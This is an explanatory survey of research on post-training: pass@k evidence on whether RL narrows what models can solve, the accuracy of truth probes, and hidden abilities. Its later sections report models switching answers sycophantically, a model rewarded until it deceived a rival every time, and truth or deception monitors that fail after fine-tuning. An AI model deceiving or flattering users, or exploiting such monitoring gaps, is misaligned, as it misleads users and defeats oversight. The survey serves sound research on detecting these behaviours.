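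The original davinci allows a cleaner test because OpenAI trained it before chatbot output had filled the web. janus's prompt for random numbers had much the same form as the assistant-style opening, with a question followed by "Ok, the integer is", yet davinci's answers were still spread fairly evenly. This was an informal test of one model, using numbers rather than metaphors, but it suggests that an assistant-like opening alone does not make a base model's answers uniform.

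## Can the base model reach answers that the post-trained model cannot?

A base model can solve some mathematics and programming problems that the post-trained model cannot, if it gets tens or hundreds of attempts. The post-trained model is usually right more often on the first attempt, but extra attempts help little when they are nearly all alike. The base model's attempts vary more, so one of them may succeed on a problem that the post-trained model gets wrong every time. Researchers disagree about how common this is, and about whether a success on the hundredth attempt shows real ability.

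### Counting attempts with pass@k

pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each sample has a probability p of being right, pass@k for that problem is

1 − (1 − p)^k

and the score on a test is the average over its problems. Take a test with two problems. The base model solves each of them 10% of the time, while the trained model always solves the first and never the second:

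| Model | pass@1 | pass@7 | pass@50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.995 |
| Trained | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The trained model is five times as accurate on a single attempt, but the base model overtakes it at seven attempts and solves nearly every problem at fifty. A different trained model that solved each problem half the time would have the same ordinary accuracy, a pass@1 of 0.50, but its pass@50 would be almost 1.

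In practice nobody knows p, and drawing k samples just once gives a noisy result. Researchers therefore draw a larger number n, count the c correct ones and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k samples that contain no correct answer. With 2 correct answers in 256 samples, the estimate of pass@128 is 0.75. Putting p = 2/256 into the first formula would give 0.63. That shortcut comes out too low on average, while the estimator is unbiased.

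### Evidence that training narrows reach

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). For mathematics, they started from base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and of Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and used six problem sets, from school exercises to competition problems. For programming and questions about pictures, they started from models that had already had some post-training, so only the mathematics results compare true base models with trained ones.

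The RLVR models did better at small k, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of samples. On Minerva, one of the mathematics sets, the 32B base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the 7B base model solved 23, and its RLVR version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On a batch of about fifty programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the RLVR version solved 20, including only one that the starting model had not solved.

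Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce, and that the base model's ability limits what the trained model can solve. They contrast this with distillation, which is SFT on a stronger model's written reasoning. A distilled 7B model scored higher than its base model at every k.

They also followed one model, Qwen2.5-7B, through training on competition-level problems. The table shows its scores on held-out problems of the same kind:

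| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Accuracy on one attempt nearly tripled, but reach fell by 5 points, or about 43 of the 821 problems. Most of that drop came after accuracy gains had slowed.

Short training did little harm to pass@256. The researchers trained models with six reinforcement learning algorithms. Three of these models slightly exceeded the base model's pass@256 on the same problems, and all six exceeded it on MATH500, an easier set. The paper therefore overstates its results when it says that base models "consistently" do better at large k.

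The trained model's less random sampling explains only part of the narrowing. When Yue and colleagues raised its temperature until its outputs had as much entropy as the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed lower. Adding a weak KL penalty (β = 0.001), which in theory should protect the reference model's alternatives, left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much worse.

### Are the late successes lucky guesses?

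Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a random guess has a one in a thousand chance of being right, and 1,024 random guesses would give a pass@1,024 of 64%. A base model's success at large k could therefore come from faulty reasoning that happens to end in the right number.

Yue and colleagues checked by hand whether the base model's rare correct answers came from sound reasoning or luck. On GSM8K, the base model solved 25 problems in fewer than 5% of its attempts, and for 24 of them at least one attempt had sound reasoning. On AIME, the same was true of 5 out of 6 problems, leaving out one unclear case. They also point out that programming showed the same pattern, and that a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

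Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) propose a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. It counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. On this measure, a 32B model trained with RLVR beat its base version at every k up to 1,024. They also explain why rewarding only the answer can improve reasoning. Sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than faulty reasoning does, so attempts with sound reasoning tend to earn more reward than the average attempt at the same problem, and training makes them more likely.

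The judge in these tests was another language model with 8 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues confirmed its reliability by hand, but because it is a reasoning model, it may favour solutions written in the style RLVR produces. Yue and colleagues' hand checks don't have this bias, but they cover only six AIME problems. Guessing probably inflates base models' scores at large k on tests with short numerical answers, but it doesn't explain the programming results.

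### Longer training and larger models

Another reply is that the early experiments trained on one subject and stopped too soon. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) trained a 1.5B reasoning model for longer and on a wider range of tasks, and reports gains of 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in programming and 54.8% on logic puzzles. But gains in ordinary scores don't show that the model can reach answers it couldn't reach before.

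*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) illustrates the difference with 29 GSM8K problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. Before the training, the model failed all 29 when it always chose the most probable token, but a single random sample was right 23.5% of the time, and it solved every problem within 64 samples. The paper also attributes modest real improvements in reasoning to longer training.

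Large-scale results suggest that reinforcement learning can at first expand the range of problems a model can solve, then stop expanding it. *Ring-Zero* (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model with a trillion parameters. The model's pass@1,024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while its pass@1 kept climbing.

An average can also hide gains and losses that cancel out. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems and found that, within 256 samples, RLVR enabled the model to solve some problems it previously couldn't, while a growing number of others became unsolved. Training only on prompts where all eight attempts had failed raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult tests. Training on prompts that the model already solved more often could lower pass@256. This suggests that much of the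 narrowing comes from continued training on problems the model has already mastered.

### Does the narrowing come from SFT?

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) suggest in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* that the order of training stages determines the outcome. They pretrained a one-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and saved checkpoints. They then trained the checkpoints with reinforcement learning alone, SFT alone, or SFT followed by reinforcement learning.

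Reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model after only 4 billion tokens of pretraining raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%, and also raised pass@32. In the usual sequence of SFT followed by reinforcement learning, SFT raised pass@32, then reinforcement learning lowered it slightly while pass@1 kept improving. Bansal and colleagues suggest that after SFT on worked solutions to the same questions, the model refines those solutions instead of exploring others.

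Bansal and colleagues also claim that narrowing arises only when SFT comes first. The Olmo 3 models that skipped SFT kept most of their diversity, but the mathematics results of Yue and colleagues contradict the claim. Their models also went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, yet could no longer reach some answers that the base models could. One possible explanation is that Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32 samples, and many of Yue and colleagues' base models needed more than that to catch up with the trained models. Another is that released base models may already have been trained on many worked solutions during pretraining, so that applying reinforcement learning directly resembles applying it after SFT.

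The benefit of direct reinforcement learning also depended on what the model had already learned. Direct reinforcement learning was less effective than SFT on the harder MATH problems. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning text to pretraining increased its gains much more than making the model four times as large.

### Why a reward needs a first success

Reinforcement learning can only reward what the model happens to produce. GRPO, the algorithm in most of these experiments, makes an answer more or less likely according to its advantage over the group of answers sampled for the same prompt:

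advantage = (reward − group average) / (group standard deviation + a small constant)

If every answer in the group is wrong, every reward equals the average, so all the advantages are 0 and the model learns nothing from the prompt. For a problem that the model solves once in a thousand attempts, a group of eight answers contains a correct one less than 1% of the time.

*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) analyzes how many attempts a simplified language model needs when only its last layer learns through policy gradients, the family of methods that includes GRPO. If the base model gives the right answer with probability α, the number of attempts grows roughly in proportion to 1/α. If the base model does no better than chance on an answer of N tokens, the number can grow exponentially with N. For example, with ten options at each of 20 steps, a blind search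 has 10²⁰ possible answers to consider. A reward that checks each step avoids this exponential growth, because the search then needs on the order of 10 × 20 = 200 checks.

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) shows the barrier in small language models. The task combines two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit. Three models learned to do each operation almost perfectly but never succeeded at combining them in 64 attempts at each of 150 test problems. After reinforcement learning, two of the models remained at zero, while the third, Gemma-3-1B, reached 48% accuracy with a single attempt per problem. Before reinforcement learning, Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training prompts at least once, which was apparently enough for it to start improving.

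A little supervised training could supply the first successes that reinforcement learning had lacked. After training on 100 examples of combined operations, Qwen3-1.7B had a pass@64 of 18%, and reinforcement learning raised this to 48%. In this case, reinforcement learning let the model solve more problems, as well as solve them more reliably.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used the same idea on mathematics. In each of three rounds, they chose 20 problems that a model had either failed to solve in 256 attempts or solved only after many, trained it on a teacher model's solutions, and then ran GRPO. Across five models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points, whereas after ordinary RLVR it fell by an average of 0.5. The RLVR results varied widely, from a gain of 24 points for Qwen3-8B on one test to a loss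 of 18 for a Llama model on another.

Cai and colleagues count 538 cases in which a model had failed in all 256 attempts, and report that 226 of these became solvable. The total number of unsolved cases fell only to 350, so 38 others must have gone from solved to unsolved. The count for one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, doesn't match its test scores, which imply 53 unsolved problems instead of 86. For the other four models, 173 of 452 cases became solvable.

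The starting scores also look too low. One of the five models is the reasoning model that Wen and colleagues used as a judge, but it solved only 15% of MATH500 on the first attempt here. The test set-up probably lowered its score, perhaps by cutting off long answers, and some of the gain may come from learning to work within those limits. The method also uses a teacher's solutions, so the results don't show that reinforcement learning alone can extend a model's reach this far.

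### Facts that almost never surface

A wrong answer in mathematics may come from a slip in the working, so these experiments say little about stored knowledge. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, tested recall directly. They ran GRPO on three models that had already been instruction-tuned, told them to answer without reasoning, and paid 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. They also removed every test question that asked for a fact in the training set. Accuracy before and after was:

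| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63.5% → 69.9% | 54.9% → 65.9% | 49.4% → 59.9% |
| Natural Questions | 30.2% → 46.4% | 22.8% → 36.9% | 21.4% → 34.1% |
| PopQA | 23.5% → 31.4% | 21.1% → 27.5% | 17.0% → 22.3% |
| SimpleQA | 5.4% → 4.7% | 3.6% → 4.3% | 4.2% → 3.9% |

The average relative gain was about 27%. SFT and DPO on the same questions gave much smaller gains, and so did taking the most common of 32 answers from the original model.

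Yang and colleagues then looked at the Natural Questions test questions that each model had got wrong. Before reinforcement learning, they had sampled 128 answers to each question. Of the questions with 9 to 16 correct samples, the trained model answered about 52% correctly. Of those with no correct samples, it answered 6% to 13% correctly.

These recoveries can't come from memorizing the answers in training, since the test facts never appeared there. Better guessing could account for some of them, for instance if the model learned what sort of answer fits such questions. But results were flat on SimpleQA, which tests obscure facts that these models mostly haven't stored, and this suggests that guessing alone doesn't achieve much. Yang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning made stored facts easier to produce. Consistent with this, the trained models matched with one or two samples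 what the originals reached with 16 or 32, and the gap narrowed considerably by 256 samples.

The most useful training questions were also ones the model had missed in all 128 samples. They made up about 18% of the data, but training on them alone gave 83% of the full improvement. Training draws five answers per question in each of eight passes, or 40 in all. If the right answer has a probability of 0.5%, it will appear at least once for about 18% of such questions, even if the model doesn't improve during training. Each correct answer then makes further correct answers more likely.

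Part of the improvement may come from clearer wording. A language model graded the answers, and Yang and colleagues compared its grades with human grades on 100 answers from before training and 100 from after. The model's count of correct answers rose from 45 to 59, but the human count rose only from 56 to 64, because the model had rejected more correct answers before training than after. The sample is too small to correct the main results, but it suggests they overstate the gain in recall.

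Another round of post-training made these facts easier to recall, so post-training doesn't only remove information from a model's answers. A wrong answer from a post-trained model, even one repeated 128 times, is therefore weak evidence that training has destroyed the fact. But the study includes no true base models, so it can't show whether the facts were already hard to recall after pretraining or whether earlier post-training made them so.

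### Absent, rare or out of practical reach

Someone who says that a model "can't" give an answer may mean that the answer is absent, that it is rare, or that it won't appear in any practical number of samples. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, point out that a language model gives many strings some probability, so a probability above zero is weak evidence of what the model can do. The practical question is whether an answer turns up within a given budget of samples and computation.

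Failed samples set only an upper limit on an answer's probability:

| Chance of the right answer per sample | Chance of missing it in all 128 samples | Samples for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 0.0001% | 29 |
| 1% | 28% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 88% | 2,995 |
| 0.0001% | 99.99% | about 3 million |

It would be unsurprising for a model to fail 128 times in a row whether its chance of giving the answer on each attempt is 1% or one in a million. A few hundred samples would probably include the 1% answer, but the one-in-a-million answer is too rare to sample for most purposes. It might still turn up in a large training run.

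An answer can usefully be called absent if the model has no information that favours it over the alternatives. Sampling can't establish that an answer is absent, and a rare success doesn't rule it out, since even a random guesser occasionally gets an AIME question right. Training the model on other questions gives better evidence. If the model then produces the answer more often than improved guessing would explain, it must already have had some information about it. If not, the answer may be absent or the training may have failed to bring it out, and researchers have to look for it in the activations.

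## Do probes read truth less accurately after post-training?

On simple factual statements, linear probes read truth about as accurately after post-training as before, and sometimes more accurately. Probes trained on ordinary facts do worse at detecting answers that a model changed to agree with the user. A probe can also fail because post-training shifted the model's activations or because the probe's training labels were ambiguous. In either case, truth may be as easy to read as before.

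### Building a truth probe

Researchers start with statements they know to be true or false, run each one through the model and record its activations, usually at the last token. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) uses pairs of statements that differ only in the answer. "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" is true, and changing the ending to "United States Marine Corps" makes it false. Because the rest of the wording is the same in both statements, a probe can't score well by relying on that wording alone.

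The simplest probe is the difference of means, t, between the activations for true and for false statements. It gives a new statement with activations h the score σ(h · t). Logistic regression instead searches for the weights w that best predict the labels. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, subtract the average activation μ from each example and fit

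P(true) = σ(w · (h − μ))

Difference of means and logistic regression can give very different results. Suppose true and false statements differ by 1 on average along each of two axes, but individual statements vary by about 0.1 along the first axis and about 10 along the second. The difference of means weights both axes equally, so noise on the second axis hides most of the difference between true and false statements, and the AUROC is only 0.56. Logistic regression learns to weight the first axis much more heavily, so it separates the statements almost perfectly.

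A flexible enough probe might find a pattern in any set of numbers. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tested for this with four kinds of probe on statements about animals. All four reached an AUROC of 1.0 on Llama-3.1-8B, but none exceeded 0.58 on the same model with random weights. The probes therefore read something the model learned in pretraining.

A probe's accuracy also depends on the layer it reads. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Poulis and colleagues trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". From layer 4 on, these probes were nearly perfect on similar statements, but up to layer 10 they got negated ones, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", almost exactly backwards. Probes from the middle layers worked on both. Asking the model to judge whether a statement is correct also changed the direction the probes found. A fair comparison of base and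 post-trained models should therefore use the same prompt for both and cover many layers.

A probe's accuracy also depends on the number of labelled examples it is trained on. Wu and Wei trained probes on base Qwen2.5 models with up to a million labels. Probes on the 0.5B model needed about 8,200 labels to get halfway from guessing to their best score, while probes on the 72B model needed about 240. The accuracy of a probe trained on few examples may therefore reflect the number of labels more than the model.

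Probes attracted interest partly because they are sometimes more accurate than the model's own answers. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared probes with direct questioning on the older models GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. On CREAK, a set of true and false claims, GPT-J's answers were right 50% of the time and the probe was right 71% of the time. On yes-or-no questions from web searches, the difference was less than one percentage point. Liu and colleagues attribute much of the probes' advantage to better calibration on uncertain answers. Cases where the probe was confidently right and the model confidently wrong were common only on CREAK.

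### Three different tests

The question of whether probes get worse after post-training covers three tests, and a model can pass one and fail another:

| Test | Where the probe trains | Where it is tested | What a lower score suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh probe | Each model separately | The same model | Truth has become harder to read |
| Probe carried between models | Base model | Post-trained model | The activations have shifted, though a fresh probe may still work |
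| Probe carried between kinds of truth | One kind of statement | Another kind, in the same model | The model represents the two kinds less alike |

### Simple facts before and after post-training

Du and colleagues ran the first two tests on Llama-3.1-8B and its post-trained versions. They had six sets of simple statements. For each set, they computed the difference of means on the other five and measured how often the resulting probe was right:

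| Test set | Base model, own probe | Instruct model, own probe | Instruct model, base model's probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 81.1% | 94.7% | 95.9% |
| Spanish–English translations | 97.2% | 95.2% | 98.9% |
| Inventors | 92.7% | 88.7% | 92.2% |
| Animal classes | 97.2% | 98.8% | 96.5% |
| Chemical symbols | 92.0% | 96.2% | 95.1% |
| General facts | 77.1% | 82.5% | 80.9% |

With newly trained probes, accuracy rose on four sets and fell on two, for an average gain of about 3 points. The base model's probe did as well on the Instruct model as the Instruct model's own probe, averaging 93.2% against 92.7%. The base model's probe can score higher because neither probe had trained on the subject of the test.

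The base model's truth direction also steered the Instruct model. Adding it to the activations pushes the model's answer from "FALSE" towards "TRUE", and subtracting it does the reverse. The base direction produced 66% to 90% of the largest possible change, depending on the set, and this was always within 4 percentage points of what the Instruct model's own direction produced.

Each prompt began with four statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, and the probe read the last token, where the model was about to write one of those words. The probe may therefore have partly read the model's upcoming answer rather than truth. The rise from 81% to 95% on cities could mean that the Instruct model represents truth more clearly, or that it is better at following the prompt's pattern.

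Du and colleagues also compared where the models retrieve facts. They took a true statement and a false one that differed only in the subject, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They copied activations from the true statement's run into the false one's, one layer and token at a time, and measured which copies pushed the answer towards "TRUE". The maps of these effects for the base and Instruct models correlated at 0.98 or more on all seven sets of statements. Activations from the base model nearly always worked in the post-trained one, but copying in the other direction often failed. Post-training seems to have kept the old representations and added new ones that the base model can't use.

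The same method does detect a change in refusal, where post-training is meant to cause one. Du and colleagues computed refusal directions from harmful and harmless requests. The Instruct model refused 98% of harmful requests. Removing its own refusal direction cut this to 1%, but removing the base model's direction left it at 95%. Adding the Instruct model's own direction made it refuse every harmless request, while adding the base model's made it refuse only 8%. Adding the base model's direction to the SFT version, however, made that version refuse 85% of harmless requests.

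The entropy neurons, which help set how widely a model spreads its probability, showed no comparable change. The base and post-trained models had largely the same entropy neurons, with similar weights. The comparison covered only weights, so differences in how strongly these neurons activate could still contribute to overconfidence.

### Probes at each stage of training

Du and colleagues compared few stages of training. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, tested the base version of OLMo-2-7B and the versions after SFT, DPO and RLVR. Their probes try to read something narrower than truth from the activations, namely the task that the prompt assigns to a particular name. Each prompt lists several names, each with a task, then adds distracting text and asks for one name's task.

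| Stage | Wrong answers out of 400 |
|---|---|
| Base | 194 |
| SFT | 58 |
| DPO | 49 |
| RLVR | 48 |

The probe's accuracy rose from 0.787 in the base model to 0.953 after SFT and then levelled off. SFT thus made the information easier for the probe to read and the model better at using it. The result is hard to check because the code behind some of the OLMo-2 figures is not public.

Reinforcement learning on its own gave a different result. Ravulapalli and Chadha followed an Olmo 3 model through 2,400 steps of training on programming tasks, starting directly from the base model. With ten names in the prompt, the share of right answers fell from 59% to 51%, while the accuracy of fresh probes showed no trend. This is weak evidence that the model kept the information but stopped using it, because with only five checkpoints, nothing short of a perfectly steady rise or fall would count as statistically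 significant. In a second analysis of training on a coding reward, the accuracy of fresh probes fell significantly, from 0.864 to 0.792.

### Training on wrong answers

In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) fine-tuned two versions of each of five models, one on correct answers and the other on plausible wrong ones. Before fine-tuning, probes separated correct from incorrect examples with an AUROC between 0.72 and 0.84. After fine-tuning, probes separated the two versions' activations from each other almost perfectly.

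This is weak evidence that the models represent truth more clearly, because the later probes could also detect which of two differently trained networks they were applied to. Zolfaghari tested this by fine-tuning two more copies on random data unrelated to honesty, and probes distinguished those copies with an AUROC of at least 0.99. The direction separating the honest and dishonest versions mostly differed from the one separating these copies, but it depended heavily on wording, and the AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 when Zolfaghari paraphrased the questions.

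The experiment shows that training on wrong answers can strongly change a model's activations. Zolfaghari does not claim that the dishonest models still represented the right answers.

### Facts and sycophantic answers

The clearest evidence of a loss comes from the third test, which carries a probe between kinds of truth. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, collected statements of five kinds:

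- definitional ("A triangle has three sides")
- empirical ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level")
- logical
- fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor")
- ethical

In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others.

They then built a set of sycophantic answers. They asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked them again with a short biography of a user who claimed expertise and preferred a particular answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted the new answer as a lie and paired it with a case where the model kept its original answer.

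Probes trained on the definitional, empirical, logical and ethical or fictional statements did much worse here, especially after post-training. For probes trained on statements of these ordinary kinds, the AUROC on sycophantic answers was:

| Model | Base | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Llama 8B | 0.74 | 0.59 |

The chat models' scores are not far from guessing, and even in the base models the probe was a mediocre detector.

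A probe trained on all the kinds together, including sycophantic answers, worked well on every kind. Post-training therefore weakened the link between sycophantic answers and ordinary falsehoods, but the chat model's activations still separate sycophantic answers from truthful ones. Finding the direction that separates them requires labelled examples of sycophancy. An overseer who trained a probe only on plain facts would miss many sycophantic answers and might wrongly conclude that the model no longer represents the difference.

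Ying and colleagues explain the failures by comparing the directions of the probes. Ordinary cosine similarity treats every axis alike, although activations hardly vary along most of them. They weight each axis by how much the test data vary:

similarity = (a · Σb) / √[(a · Σa)(b · Σb)]

Here a and b are the two probes' weights and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data. Probes with weights (1, 5) and (1, −5) have an ordinary cosine similarity of −0.92, so they look almost opposite. If the data have a variance of 100 along the first axis and 0.01 along the second, the probes' weighted similarity is 0.995, because the axis on which they differ hardly affects any score. Across pairs of datasets, weighted similarity predicted almost perfectly how well a probe would transfer (R² = 0.98), while ordinary similarity did much worse (R² = 0.56). The probes for sycophancy and for ordinary truth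 were more alike in the base models than in the chat models.

Calling the changed answers lies assumes that the model still believed its first answer. The view of a user with a PhD in mathematics is some evidence about a mathematics question, so the model may have revised its estimate. In that case, a good truth probe should rate the new answer as true, and the probe's low score would not be a failure. Post-training could then have made models easier to persuade instead of separating two kinds of falsehood. The experiment doesn't distinguish these explanations.

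### Fixed probes go out of date

Training a new probe for every release takes time and labelled data, so overseers may want to reuse an old one. Du and colleagues' results suggest this can work for simple facts. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, found the same for probes that detect harmful requests. Tsatsos trained the probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to the developers' chat versions and to versions fine-tuned on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1.

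The direction from safe to unsafe requests had rotated by 17° to 35°, but the AUROC on XSTest, where harmless requests contain the same alarming words as harmful ones, changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. A rotation of this size does limited damage because a probe at an angle θ to the new direction keeps cos θ of the separation between the groups, which is still 82% at 35°.

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) found that fixed probes often fail after further fine-tuning. Fine-tuning two already instruction-tuned models with LoRA lowered the probes' AUROC by at least 0.05 in 43% of cases. Storing the weights at lower precision instead had this effect in fewer than 4%.

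The damage depended strongly on what the probe was meant to detect. Across all updates, 57% of results for personal-information probes showed a drop of this size, compared with 8% for probes on XSTest. The two studies therefore agree on XSTest, the dataset they share. Neither tested truth probes, so they show that a fixed probe can fail, but not how often a fixed truth probe would.

Probes that Duan retrained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance, so in most cases the information was still readable and the fixed probe was out of date. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found a more extreme drop in small models, where fixed probes fell nearly to chance within 1,500 steps of continued training. A linear map with a constant shift, fitted to pairs of old and new activations without labels, restored the probes in all nine cases. Rotation alone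 accounted for only about half of the drift.

Retraining a probe doesn't always recover all the lost accuracy. In Ravulapalli and Chadha's analysis of training on a coding reward, accuracy fell by 0.150 for a fixed probe and by 0.072 for fresh probes, so about half of the fixed probe's loss remained after retraining.

These results matter for studies that use fixed probes to measure a model's beliefs. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) fits truth probes on an unmodified model, freezes them and scores them on fine-tuned versions to assess how coherent the new beliefs are. A low score could mean that the beliefs have changed or the activations have drifted. Fitting a new probe to the fine-tuned model on the same statements would help distinguish the two.

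### When the labels do not single out truth

Fresh probes can mislead too. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, demonstrates this with a game in which the model sees a secret bit, 0 or 1. It should report the bit truthfully to an ally and give the opposite value to a rival:

| Who asks | Secret bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

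If researchers train a probe only on the ally's questions, the true bit and the prescribed answer are the same label, so the data can't determine which of them the probe has learned. On the rival's questions, the two labels are opposites, so the probe's AUROCs for them add up to 1, and a very low AUROC for the true bit means a very high one for the prescribed answer.

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it deceived the rival every time. At the final layer, a probe trained on the ally's questions had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on the rival's questions, ranking the cases almost perfectly backwards. A probe trained on questions from both players could still read the true bit from the same activations, with an AUROC of 1.000.

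The second probe had about twice as many training examples, including labelled cases of deception, which an overseer may not have. The secret bit also appeared in the prompt, so the probe may have read a stored copy of it. In a harder version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. Probes trained on both players' questions still reached 1.000 on this version in the later layers of an instructed Gemma-2-9B, but reward training never produced reliable deception on it.

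Retraining a probe can create a difference that a fixed probe doesn't show. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B different instructions to deceive a rival, without changing the model's weights. For one instruction, a freshly trained probe and a fixed one both scored perfectly on an ally's questions, but on the rival's questions the fresh probe scored 0.080 and the fixed one 0.986. Jayabahu recommends reporting results from both kinds of probe, and training probes on honest and deceptive cases together where labelled examples exist.

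Ambiguous labels may affect earlier reports of failing probes. Jayabahu cites a study by Taufeeque and colleagues in which the average AUROC of deception probes on unfamiliar tasks fell to 0.376 after RLVR. Jayabahu did not rerun that study, so we don't know whether ambiguous labels explain its result.

A similar problem arises with the probe that Ying and colleagues trained on all kinds of truth. In one of their datasets, the model is told to pretend to be dishonest, so false statements count as honest, because the user expects them, and true ones count as lies. A probe that read only literal truth would score 0 on this set and 1 on ordinary facts, but the combined probe did well on both. It must be reading something that depends on context, such as whether a statement is what the user asked for. That may be useful for detecting deception, but it doesn't directly measure which statements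 the model represents as true.

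## Are the lost distinctions erased, or kept but no longer used?

Post-training usually leaves a distinction in the model's activations even when the answers stop depending on it. The clearest evidence comes from small networks, where researchers can know exactly what pretraining taught and what the later reward ignored. In small transformers, a distinction vanished only after very long training that also kept shrinking the weights. Evidence from full-size language models is more limited but supports the same conclusion.

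### Wrappers and bypasses

The idea that fine-tuning hides abilities more often than it removes them was already current in 2023. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to count how often the letters a, b and c occurred in a string, then fine-tuned them to count only b. In some of the fine-tuning data, b always occurred exactly once more than a, so a model could still count a and add one. These models became bad at counting a, but a linear probe could still recover the number of a's from their activations. If the fine-tuning had used a small learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability. Jain and colleagues call the removable part a wrapper.

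Researchers trained small models to write children's stories and then fine-tuned them to leave out plot twists. In one version, the share of stories with a twist fell to 12%, the same as for a model that had never trained on twists. When both models then trained on stories with twists, the fine-tuned model reached 56% after 30 steps, while the other reached 31%. The fine-tuned model learned faster because it had kept a trace of its earlier ability.

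Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, compared the internals of GPT-2 medium before and after DPO trained it to avoid offensive language. The base model contains vectors that make offensive words more likely when triggered by certain inputs. DPO cut the model's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 but hardly changed these vectors. Tiny changes across many layers added up to shift the model's activations so that they triggered the vectors less often. When Lee and colleagues made seven of the vectors much easier to trigger, the score rose back to 0.458. This shows that the vectors still work, but it is weaker evidence of how DPO reduced their effect, because a boost of that size might make any model more toxic.

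*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up that Lee also worked on, found this explanation incomplete. Setting only the toxic neurons in four base models to their post-DPO activity levels reproduced between 2.5% and 24% of DPO's effect. The rest came from small shifts across all the neurons of the same type. The toxic vectors survive in this account too, but no small group of neurons turns toxicity on or off.

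Later studies have mostly supported the view that post-training reuses what pretraining built. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) lists several of these studies, including one in which fine-tuning strengthened an existing mechanism for tracking objects in a text. However, the counting and toxicity experiments concern behaviour that training changed directly. The reward in post-training usually ignores whether a model can tell a 60% guess from a 90% one, and these experiments don't show what happens to distinctions that the reward ignores.

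### A source whose hidden states are known

Li and colleagues studied this case with artificial sources of text, for which they could calculate the exact probabilities a perfect predictor would assign. Each source is a hidden Markov model. It moves at random between hidden states, and its current state determines how likely each token is.

Suppose a source writes the letters A and B, sometimes as capitals and sometimes in lower case. At every step it is in an A state or a B state and, independently, in a capitals state or a lower-case state. The token shows each state correctly 90% of the time, and each state carries over to the next step 80% of the time. A reader who starts with no information and sees "A" should be 90% sure that the source was in its capitals state. The probability that it will be in that state at the next step is

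0.9 · 0.8 + 0.1 · 0.2 = 0.74

If the next token is also a capital, Bayes' rule raises the 74% to 96%, and allowing for a possible switch lowers it to 78%. The belief state is the set of probabilities the reader assigns to all the hidden states. Shai and colleagues found it in the activations of small transformers.

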